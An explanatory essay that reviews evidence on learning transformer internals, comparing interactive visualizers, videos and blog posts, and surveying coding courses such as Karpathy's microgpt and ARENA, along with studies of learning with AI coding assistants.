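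The most obvious difference is scale. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers have many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one. For each token, a small network called a router scores every expert and selects a few. Kimi K2 selects 8 out of 384, plus one that every token uses, so it uses only about 32 billion of its parameters per token. In GPT-2, every token passes through the same MLP, so Transformer Explainer does not show routing.

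GPT-2 also had no chat training, so its response to a question doesn't show how a current assistant would answer. An assistant still predicts one token at a time, but markers in the text show where each speaker's turn begins.

A visualizer usually shows the single pass that produces one token, but reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Pressing Transformer Explainer's "Generate" button repeatedly does show that one early choice of token can change everything that follows, which is important for understanding these models.

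Current models still handle tokens, add each block's output to a running vector, and convert scores into probabilities as GPT-2 does. They also still use queries, keys and values, although some layers no longer compute a softmax attention pattern. The position vector in the embedding view is mostly out of date, since newer models usually rotate queries and keys instead. According to a note on *The Illustrated Transformer*, Alammar has updated that explanation in a book chapter that covers rotary positions and the sharing of keys and values between heads. For someone who already understands GPT-2, that chapter is a better next step than another GPT-2 visualizer.

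## What tests of learners have found

The most direct evidence of what people learn from a visualizer comes from an experiment that Cho and colleagues presented in April 2026 at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference. They compared Transformer Explainer, which they had built, with a blog post and a video on the same subject.

### A tool, a blog post and a video

Cho and colleagues used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit people who were interested in how text-based AI works but knew little about it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to Transformer Explainer, Jay Alammar's blog post *The Illustrated GPT-2* or 3Blue1Brown's videos on transformers. They had chosen six learning objectives with three instructors and cut material unrelated to these from the blog post and the video, so that each took about 30 minutes. Participants could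 study for up to 45 minutes and then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions, such as what queries, keys and values do.

The final sample had 90 people, 30 in each group. The tool's users got 73.3 per cent of the answers right, or about five of the seven. The video and blog groups scored lower, and about the same as each other, though the text of the paper does not give either average. For each comparison with the tool, p was 0.021, meaning that a lead this large would occur in only about 2 per cent of such experiments if the tool were no better than the other material.

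The lead varied by topic:

| Topic | Interactive element in the tool | Significant lead for the tool's users |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text one token at a time | "Generate" button | None reported |
| Overall architecture | Flow diagram | Over the video (p = 0.026) |
| Tokens and embeddings | Expandable view | None reported |
| Attention | Animated calculation | Borderline, over both (p = 0.056) |
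| MLP blocks | None of their own | None reported |
| Probabilities and sampling | Temperature, top-k and top-p controls | Over the blog post (p = 0.011) |

These results do not support the claim, in one of the paper's captions, that understanding was significantly higher across all the objectives. Every topic except attention had only one question. If about 70 per cent of people answer a question correctly, two groups of 30 must differ by about 23 percentage points to pass the usual test of significance. The tool may therefore have helped with other topics too, but the quiz was too short to detect it.

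Scores on MLP blocks were comparatively low, and Cho and colleagues suspect this is because the topic had no interactive element of its own. That is plausible, but embeddings did have one and still showed no significant lead. The tool also includes a written guide to each step, which participants rated as its most useful feature. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the guide from that of the interactive controls.

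### How much weight the result can bear

The researchers used one-sided tests, which check only whether the tool was better. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-values. The overall result would still pass the usual 5 per cent threshold (p = 0.042), but the lead over the video on architecture would narrowly miss it (p = 0.052).

The exclusions are a more serious concern. Cho and colleagues removed 38 of the 128 initial participants for failing attention checks, rushing the quiz or spending too little time on the material. Such rules are reasonable in paid online studies. But the attention checks covered details of each material, such as the range of the tool's temperature slider, so they may have been harder to pass in one group than in another. Cho and colleagues do not report how many people they removed from each group or what the result is with those people included.

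Two of the three instructors who helped set the objectives and review the questions also co-wrote the paper. The quiz covered only ideas found in all three materials, which limits the advantage their involvement could give the tool. Nobody supervised the participants. One user of the tool called its visuals "useful in aiding comprehension while I was doing the quiz", which could mean that the user remembered them or still had the page open.

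Finally, the test used edited videos in a single session. The editing may have removed examples that make the ideas easier to remember. The test provides little evidence about people who watch the full lessons over several days and pause to work through the calculations.

### A second test of Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues compared Transformer Explainer with their own tool, PatchLens, so they had an interest in PatchLens doing better. They randomly assigned 61 people without a background in AI to use one of the two tools, then asked them 13 questions with four options each, on which guessing would average 3.25 correct answers. Transformer Explainer's users averaged 8.66 and PatchLens users 7.44.

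The difference of 1.22 questions is inconclusive, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a lead of 2.78 for Transformer Explainer to a lead of 0.34 for PatchLens. The researchers excluded six people, and including them reduces the difference to 0.54. The 38 exclusions in the CHI experiment could also have had a large effect on its result.

The answer key is also debatable for a question about how a model without search tools produced a correct answer. The expected reply is that the model generated the answer from patterns and looked nothing up, while the reply that it applied facts memorised in training is marked wrong. But Google DeepMind's team recommended treating some early MLP layers as a lookup table for memorised facts. Someone who had understood *How might LLMs store facts* could reasonably choose the reply marked wrong.

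The study also leaves some doubt about why Transformer Explainer works. In the CHI experiment, 26 of its 30 users named interactivity as one of the most helpful features, and many specifically mentioned entering their own text. But when Lincroft and colleagues recorded what people typed, only 1 of 29 Transformer Explainer users wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with 21 of 32 PatchLens users. Nine of the Transformer Explainer users ran no prompt, and most of the others just added words to the default sentence. The group still answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly, so writing original prompts cannot be essential to learning these ideas.

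Nearly half of the Transformer Explainer group complained of unfamiliar terms or missing background, compared with about a tenth of the PatchLens group. The PatchLens group more often struggled with the controls. Kasner and Dušek likewise classify Transformer Explainer as a tool for researchers or relatively knowledgeable audiences. Its vocabulary should be easier for someone who has already watched a lesson on transformers.

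### Preferences and smaller evaluations

Before the CHI experiment, Cho and colleagues had 145 people try both Transformer Explainer and a blog post. The tool was preferred by 74 per cent, and participants rated it higher for enjoyment and willingness to use it again. Its ratings for ease of use and ease of understanding left more room for improvement, so the researchers added the written guide. The preference is a good reason to expect people to keep using the tool, but it is not evidence that they learned more. The CNN Explainer paper also relies on a qualitative user study rather than a quiz comparing the tool with another format.

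Gao and colleagues measured knowledge when they evaluated TransforLearn, but with only 16 beginners. Half used TransforLearn and half read well-known blog posts. The researchers scored their answers to eight questions from 1 to 5, and the TransforLearn group averaged higher on seven. However, both groups could consult their material while answering. One question was about the parts of the MLP block, which the blog posts hardly described. The blog readers could not find the answer and guessed, so the scores on that question mostly reflect what each material covered rather than how well it taught.

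The exception was a question about what residual connections and layer normalisation are for and how they work, on which the blog readers averaged 3.75 and the TransforLearn users 3.25. The blog stated the purpose, while the TransforLearn users tried to infer it from what they saw and often got it partly wrong. With eight people per group, the difference could be chance, but it is plausible because watching numbers change shows what an operation does, not why a designer included it.

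### Interactive articles against static text

The largest study, *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), tested 605 people, each on one of four subjects: language models, fairness, diversity or the assumptions built into datasets. One group used an interactive article from Google, another read a static PDF of the same text, and a third had no tutorial. Before and after, participants had to identify the problem and choose a remedy in realistic cases, such as a recruiting program that disadvantages some applicants.

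After adjusting for earlier scores, Zhao and colleagues found that users of the interactive articles scored 1 percentage point higher than the PDF readers and 4 points higher than people with no tutorial. Neither difference was significant. Given the size of the study, an advantage of more than about 7 points over the PDF is unlikely.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that interactive articles are effective, mainly because their readers' scores rose on three of the subjects. But scores on the dataset questions also rose, from 46 to 58 per cent, among people who had no tutorial. Perhaps the later questions were easier, or the earlier ones had made people think about the issue. Without this third group for comparison, such a rise would have looked like learning. The CHI experiment had no group without material and no quiz beforehand, so it can compare the three materials but not show how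 much anyone learned.

Language models were the exception among the four subjects, as scores fell somewhat in all three groups. The interactive article let readers hide a word in a sentence and see how a model's guesses changed with the surrounding words. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the probabilistic behaviour of language models is harder to grasp and needs more guidance. Another possibility is that predicting hidden words has too little to do with the test questions, which were about problems in real uses of AI.

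### Felt and tested understanding

In the CHI experiment, the video group scored lower on the quiz than the tool's users but rated their understanding about as highly. One person who rated their understanding 4 out of 5 later wrote, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details." Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth explanation can create an illusion of understanding.

The evidence for this is weaker than "about as highly" suggests, because the researchers only found no significant difference between two groups of 30. On a separate question, the video group reported less confidence than the tool's users that they could explain the basics of a transformer (p = 0.047). Some of them may have understood the video while watching it but then forgotten the details.

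Similar gaps appear after hands-on material, so video cannot be the only cause:

| Group | Self-rating out of 5 | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| PatchLens users | 3.45 | 57% correct |
| Transformer Explainer users in the same study | 3.30 | 67% correct |
| Readers of the interactive article on language models | Rose from 3.56 to 3.77 | Some decline |

The ratings in the last row cover AI in general, including everyday use, so they match the test less closely than the other ratings do.

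In the study by Lincroft and colleagues, people who rated themselves higher also tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 for PatchLens and 0.52 for Transformer Explainer. But 15 of the 61 participants gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics, and the study could not establish whether people knew which topics they had understood. Learners can check this by closing the video or tool and trying to answer questions about each topic. Several people in the CHI video group asked for such quizzes.

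Lower confidence can also be a good sign. In the workshop that preceded PatchLens, some philosophy students became less confident that they could explain how a language model produces text. These students had been the most confident beforehand, and they made competent observations about the model's predictions.

### Retention, transfer and research skills

After a single session with Transformer Explainer, most beginners can choose the right description of how a language model generates text, and they seem to learn more about sampling than people who read a blog post instead. The evidence that the tool helps with the overall architecture and attention is weaker. These ideas are useful for following an argument about AI risk, but recognising a correct description is easier than producing one.

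None of these experiments measured retention. Participants took the tests immediately after studying, so the tool's lead over the video could have grown or disappeared within a week.

There is little evidence on transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to new problems. Zhao and colleagues also asked participants about subjects they had not studied, and treated similar scores on studied and unstudied subjects as a sign of successful transfer. Someone who learned nothing about either would meet that standard. The group that used the interactive article on language models met it, although its scores on language models had not improved. In a direct comparison of the formats, participants who used the interactive articles scored significantly higher on unstudied subjects than those who had no tutorial, but not significantly higher than those who used the PDFs.

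Knowing how a model works may not make people better at using one either. Lincroft and colleagues cite a study in which a short lesson on the mechanism and limits of ChatGPT did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of its correct ones. They also cite a two-hour workshop that improved how accurately students judged a model's responses. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), 162 first-year students in Finland explained why language models produce strange text, before and after a homework task with a tool called Little Language Machine. The researchers sorted the explanations into eight kinds but did not try to measure individual learning.

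No study has tested whether learners are ready for safety research. The participants were mostly members of the public or ordinary students, and Cho and colleagues deliberately left detailed mathematics out of their quiz. A suitable test would give learners an unfamiliar small transformer and ask them to calculate an attention head's output, predict what removing the head would do, and choose an experiment to check the prediction. Comparing the scores of people who had prepared with videos, visualizers or programming exercises, and retesting them a month later, would show which preparation is most useful for research.

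## Courses in which learners build networks in code

A learner who builds a network in code has to work out every detail, including those a video can skip. The main courses differ in how much code they supply and how learners find out whether their own code is right.

### What learners build

Andrej Karpathy's free course, *Zero to Hero*, begins with an empty file. It lists eight video lectures, about 14.5 hours in total, for people who know Python and some basic mathematics. The first lecture builds micrograd, which records every addition and multiplication in a calculation and then applies the chain rule backwards through them. The next five build models that predict text letter by letter. In one of these, the learner works out all the gradients of a small network by hand instead of calling the library function that normally computes them. The seventh lecture builds a small GPT, and the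 eighth builds a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *The Zero-to-Hero Lecture Arc*, a reading map of the series, includes a ninth lecture that reproduces the smallest GPT-2.

In February 2026 Karpathy condensed much of this material into a single file of 200 lines of plain Python. *microgpt* explains the program step by step. The program trains a transformer on 32,000 names to generate new ones, such as "kamon" and "karai". The transformer has one layer, four attention heads and 4,192 parameters, less than a third as many as the digit network.

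In Jeremy Howard's *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*, from the organisation fast.ai, learners train an image classifier with a ready-made library in the first lesson and study how it works later. Nanda and Smith call fast.ai a good introduction but say it takes more effort than interpretability requires. They recommend a GPT-2 template with automatic tests, which covers only the transformer.

ARENA covers the widest range. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, describes working through it alone. The fundamentals chapter has six sets of exercises, including ones on image-recognition networks, optimisation and writing a training library like micrograd. The next chapter opens with "Transformers from Scratch", where learners build GPT-2. According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Transformers from scratch*, an unofficial companion, they first check their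 code by loading OpenAI's trained weights into it, then train a smaller transformer and generate text. After its January 2026 programme, ARENA launched a new exercise website and added a chapter on alignment science, along with material on linear probes and attribution graphs.

### Decisions that a video can skip

Kaieda's trouble with ARENA's exercises came mostly from tensor shapes, not mathematics. A tensor is an array of numbers, and its shape lists the size of each dimension. When GPT-2 small processes 8 texts of 100 tokens, the residual stream has the shape (8, 100, 768). For attention, the learner must split each vector among 12 heads and put the heads before the positions, which gives (8, 12, 100, 64).

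A program that reshapes the tensor directly to (8, 12, 100, 64) runs without an error because the total number of entries is right. But the first head then gets all 768 numbers for the first eight tokens and a third of those for the ninth, instead of 64 numbers for every token. The correct code first reshapes the tensor to (8, 100, 12, 64) and then swaps the two middle dimensions. Nanda and Smith strongly recommend einops and einsum, tools in which the programmer labels each dimension. These tools make such mistakes easier to see, though Kaieda at first could not follow how einops rearranged the dimensions either.

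The learner also has to choose the initial weights. Sanderson says in his lesson on gradient descent that they are random, but their size matters too. Karpathy's microgpt draws them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the weights were all zero, every vector in the network would be zero, and changing any single weight would leave all the output scores at zero. Every gradient would therefore be zero, and the weights would never change.

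The loss before training provides a simple check on the initial weights. The model has 27 possible tokens (26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name), so giving each token equal probability produces a loss of ln 27 ≈ 3.30. If the untrained model's loss is far higher, the initial weights are probably too large and make it assign high probability to tokens that are mostly wrong. One of Karpathy's lectures spends nearly two hours on the scale of activations and gradients and on a normalisation method that helps control it.

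Learners must also decide whether to copy the residual stream's running vector before or after normalising it. microgpt copies the vector first, then normalises it, runs the block and adds the copy to the block's output. It normalises by dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so (10, 0) becomes (1.41, 0). If the block then outputs (0, 1), the new running vector should be (10, 1), but a learner who makes the copy after normalising gets (1.41, 1).

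That program also runs, and the model may still learn to produce plausible names. But the running vector is no longer the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added, the property that makes the residual stream so useful in interpretability. Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer* can add to the confusion because it draws the original 2017 design, in which normalisation comes after the addition. GPT-2 normalises only the input to each block, so someone who codes from Alammar's diagram builds a different network.

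Writing the training library also teaches learners that when a variable affects the output in more than one way, its gradient is the sum of the contributions. In Karpathy's example, L = ab + a with a = 2 and b = 3, the variable a affects L through both terms, so its gradient is 3 + 1 = 4. The code has to add the second contribution to the first with "+=", because "=" would overwrite one of them and leave a gradient of 3.

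### Leaving out the causal mask

Sanderson and Sun explain why attention needs a causal mask, but viewers never see what happens without one. Because microgpt processes one token at a time and stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, later tokens are not there to attend to and the program needs no mask. Most training code processes all positions at once for speed. Suppose a learner rewrites microgpt that way and forgets the mask. For the name "emma", the model then has this information:

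| Current token | Token to predict | Visible with the mask | Visible without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | e | start | start, e, m, m, a |
| e | m | start, e | start, e, m, m, a |
| first m | m | start, e, m | start, e, m, m, a |
| second m | a | start, e, m, m | start, e, m, m, a |
| a | end | start, e, m, m, a | start, e, m, m, a |

Without the mask, each of the first four answers is available in the input, one position ahead. A single attention head can learn to attend to the next position and copy its letter, which requires no knowledge of names. The model can also learn to predict the end marker when there is no next position.

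In 1,000 training steps, microgpt normally reduces the loss from about 3.3 to 2.37, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 9 per cent each time. Without the mask, the loss could fall below 0.1, equivalent to a probability of more than 90 per cent. A loss that low is implausible because even a model that had memorised every name could not reliably predict the first letter. If it gave the right letter a probability of 1 in 10, the loss on that prediction would be 2.3, which would add 0.46 to the average loss over the five predictions for "emma".

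When the model starts generating a name, it has only the start marker, so there is no next letter to copy. In training, a position with nothing after it was always the end of a name, so the model will probably stop too early or produce nonsense.

Longer texts have much the same problem. If the learner trains on passages of 256 characters, the model can copy 255 of the answers and has to predict only the last one. If its loss is 2.5 there and almost zero on the others, the average is about 0.01. But generating text uses only the prediction at the last position, which training has hardly improved.

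Testing the model on new text does not reveal a missing mask, because the model can see the answers in that text too. Checking tensor shapes does not help either, since the grid of attention scores has the same shape with and without a mask. *Masking in code*, a set of interview notes, gives this as the reason many masking bugs survive automatic tests. A better test is to change the last letter of the input and check that the predictions at all earlier positions stay exactly the same.

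Leaving out the mask would have a different effect in ARENA, which uses trained weights. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with a mask, so without one its attention heads would receive information they never had in training. The predictions would probably get worse at once, whereas in a model trained without the mask they seem to get much better.

### When to start coding

In September 2025, Neel Nanda advised learners to spend at most a month on the basics of interpretability, including coding a simple transformer from scratch, and then several weeks on small research projects lasting one to five days each. Nanda warns that academics in particular often spend months reading papers before they write any code. Code gives quick feedback, and working on a project shows learners which gaps in their knowledge matter.

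In one of Nanda's suggested exercises, the learner finds a direction from the average activations for 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, and adds it to GPT-2's residual stream. Another language model then rates whether the generated text has become happier. The learner has to decide which layer to use, how strongly to add the direction and how to measure the effect, none of which is required when watching an arrow move from "man" to "woman" in a visual explanation.

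The argument for starting with pictures is that beginners need to know what their code is supposed to do. Kaieda could read the mathematics but still spent time "moving my hands without understanding what was happening". University courses often put ideas first for this reason. In Stanford's *CS 224N Winter 2026 Assignment 3* (2026), students work on the intuition behind attention and derive properties of positional encodings before they code a transformer. Karpathy and Graham's *MicroGPT and Interactive Walkthrough*, a lab for a university course on machine learning and network security, combines both approaches. Graham added illustrations and a link to Bycroft's visualizer to Karpathy's text.

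The two positions are easy to reconcile. Nanda objects to months of reading, while the 3Blue1Brown lessons that MAIA assigns take about two hours, so a future researcher can watch them first with little delay. A month of programming is hard to justify for someone who only wants to follow arguments about AI risk.

### Time, completion and results

ARENA's impact reports have the most detailed figures on a coding course for AI safety. The programme takes five weeks in London, including an optional first week on fundamentals, and participants rate their own skills out of 10 before and after:

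| | January to February 2026 | May to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 370 | 571 |
| Participants at the end | 29 | 26 |
| Neural network fundamentals | 6.2 to 8.7 | 5.7 to 8.0 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
| Identifying circuits | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Estimated time to learn the material alone | 9.4 weeks | 9.6 weeks |

In the second of these programmes, participants' confidence in building a one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10, and ARENA reports that 16 of the 26 participants gave themselves a 10. People who have just built one are well placed to judge whether they can. A confidence rating for interpretability as a whole is less informative, because participants may not know what a 10 would require.

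ARENA has no comparison group. It accepts fewer than one in ten applicants, and many of those accepted would have learned quickly without it. In their review of the 2023 programme, O'Rourke and McDougall planned to measure learning by methods other than self-reports and to judge final projects by shared criteria. Three years later, the reports still rely mainly on surveys.

Only one of the 27 people who started the programme in May 2026 left early, but some participants said that they and others had got through only about half of the exercises in the week on transformers and interpretability.

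People who study alone are probably much less likely to finish, but there seem to be no published figures. ARENA lets them set their own pace and has an online group for finding study partners. One participant in the summer programme thought they could have learned the material nearly as fast alone, and valued ARENA mainly for "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

Estimates of how long self-study takes vary widely. Participants in the summer of 2026 thought they would have needed 2.4 weeks to learn the transformer and interpretability material on their own. In *ARENA learning experience*, a learner who used an older version recorded only 8 hours on that chapter, including 3 on building the transformer. The whole course took 42.7 hours, but this learner skipped many exercises, including some of the harder ones on interpretability. Eight hours is realistic for sampling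 the chapter, but anyone who wants to do research will probably need several times as long.

The summer group's estimate for this chapter was lower than the 3.2 weeks ARENA had reported for the previous group. AI assistants may have made self-study faster, or the difference may just reflect who took part, since the estimate for the fundamentals chapter rose from 1.6 to 2.6 weeks.

The exercises are free, and learners can run most of them in Google Colab, a website that provides computing power. The programme in London is much more expensive because it includes teaching, office space, food and accommodation. O'Rourke and McDougall called the 2023 version, which gave participants at least 240 hours of study, "quite expensive to run".

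### Copying along and using AI assistants

A learner can copy the code from one of Karpathy's lectures and end up with a working program without understanding it. *Understanding Causal Attention* (2023) is by someone who had trained small transformers using his tutorials but still had trouble seeing how the triangular mask makes tokens attend only to earlier ones. The homework in *Transformers* (2025), a course at the University of Tartu's Institute of Computer Science, reveals such gaps by having students watch Karpathy's GPT lecture, write down what confused them and answer questions such as why head size affects how attention is scaled.

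Learners can now have an AI assistant write some or all of the code. Karpathy already uses GitHub Copilot for help with the code in his GPT lecture, and a coding agent can now produce a small transformer within minutes. The finished program is of little use to learners, who could download microgpt instead, so the exercise is worth doing only for the understanding they gain. Its value therefore depends on how much they still learn when an assistant does some of the work.

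Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computer science students three beginner's tasks in the language C. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others could use an ordinary web search:

| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

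The difference in recall was there from the start and did not grow significantly over the two days. The students with ChatGPT therefore seem to have learned less, rather than forgotten faster. Some questions were about details of the submitted code, so the scores partly measure how well students knew their own programs.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found a similar trade-off when 54 students built a variation on tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their code, while the other had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less well. Among them, those who pasted in their prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least. Because the students chose how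 to use the agent, this last result may partly reflect less initial interest in the code.

Other experiments are more encouraging. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier study of Python beginners, in which AI help improved performance without significantly affecting retention a week later. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 people learned algorithms with an ordinary assistant, with an AI teacher that withheld complete solutions, or with a platform that also withheld them but let learners run and debug code. The platform's users improved the most, both among learners with high initial scores and among those with low ones. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and the researchers were testing their own platform.

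Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had students learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Students who had used AI did better on later tests taken without it. A week later, the advantage remained for those who had used AI as a tutor but had faded for those who had let it write for them. The students wrote essays rather than programs, but the pattern fits the coding experiments, in which the harm appeared when the assistant could produce the work itself.

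Advice about using AI well may not be enough. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, compared four ways of teaching 431 programming students to write prompts that help them learn. The most active method improved their prompts far more than a two-sentence reminder did, but the groups' final exam results did not differ. Assessment may have more influence on how students use AI. In *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026), many students handed real coding problems to AI, sometimes without understanding the result. Others limited their use, partly because of an upcoming coding exam.

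None of these experiments asked people to build a neural network, so their results only suggest how to do so. The safest approach is to write the attention calculation, the mask and the additions to the residual stream by hand, and to use the assistant for explanations and unfamiliar library functions. Kaieda liked working with Claude Code because it could answer questions that ARENA's hints didn't, and help set up experiments to check the answers. Nanda suggests explaining a technique to a language model in one's own words and asking it to criticise the explanation.

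After building a working transformer, a learner can ask an agent to put one mistake into it, then try to find the mistake from the loss and the generated text. This is good practice for research in which agents write much of the code, because a bug such as a missing causal mask can look like an excellent result. Agentic coding was among the most frequent requests for new material from ARENA's summer participants.
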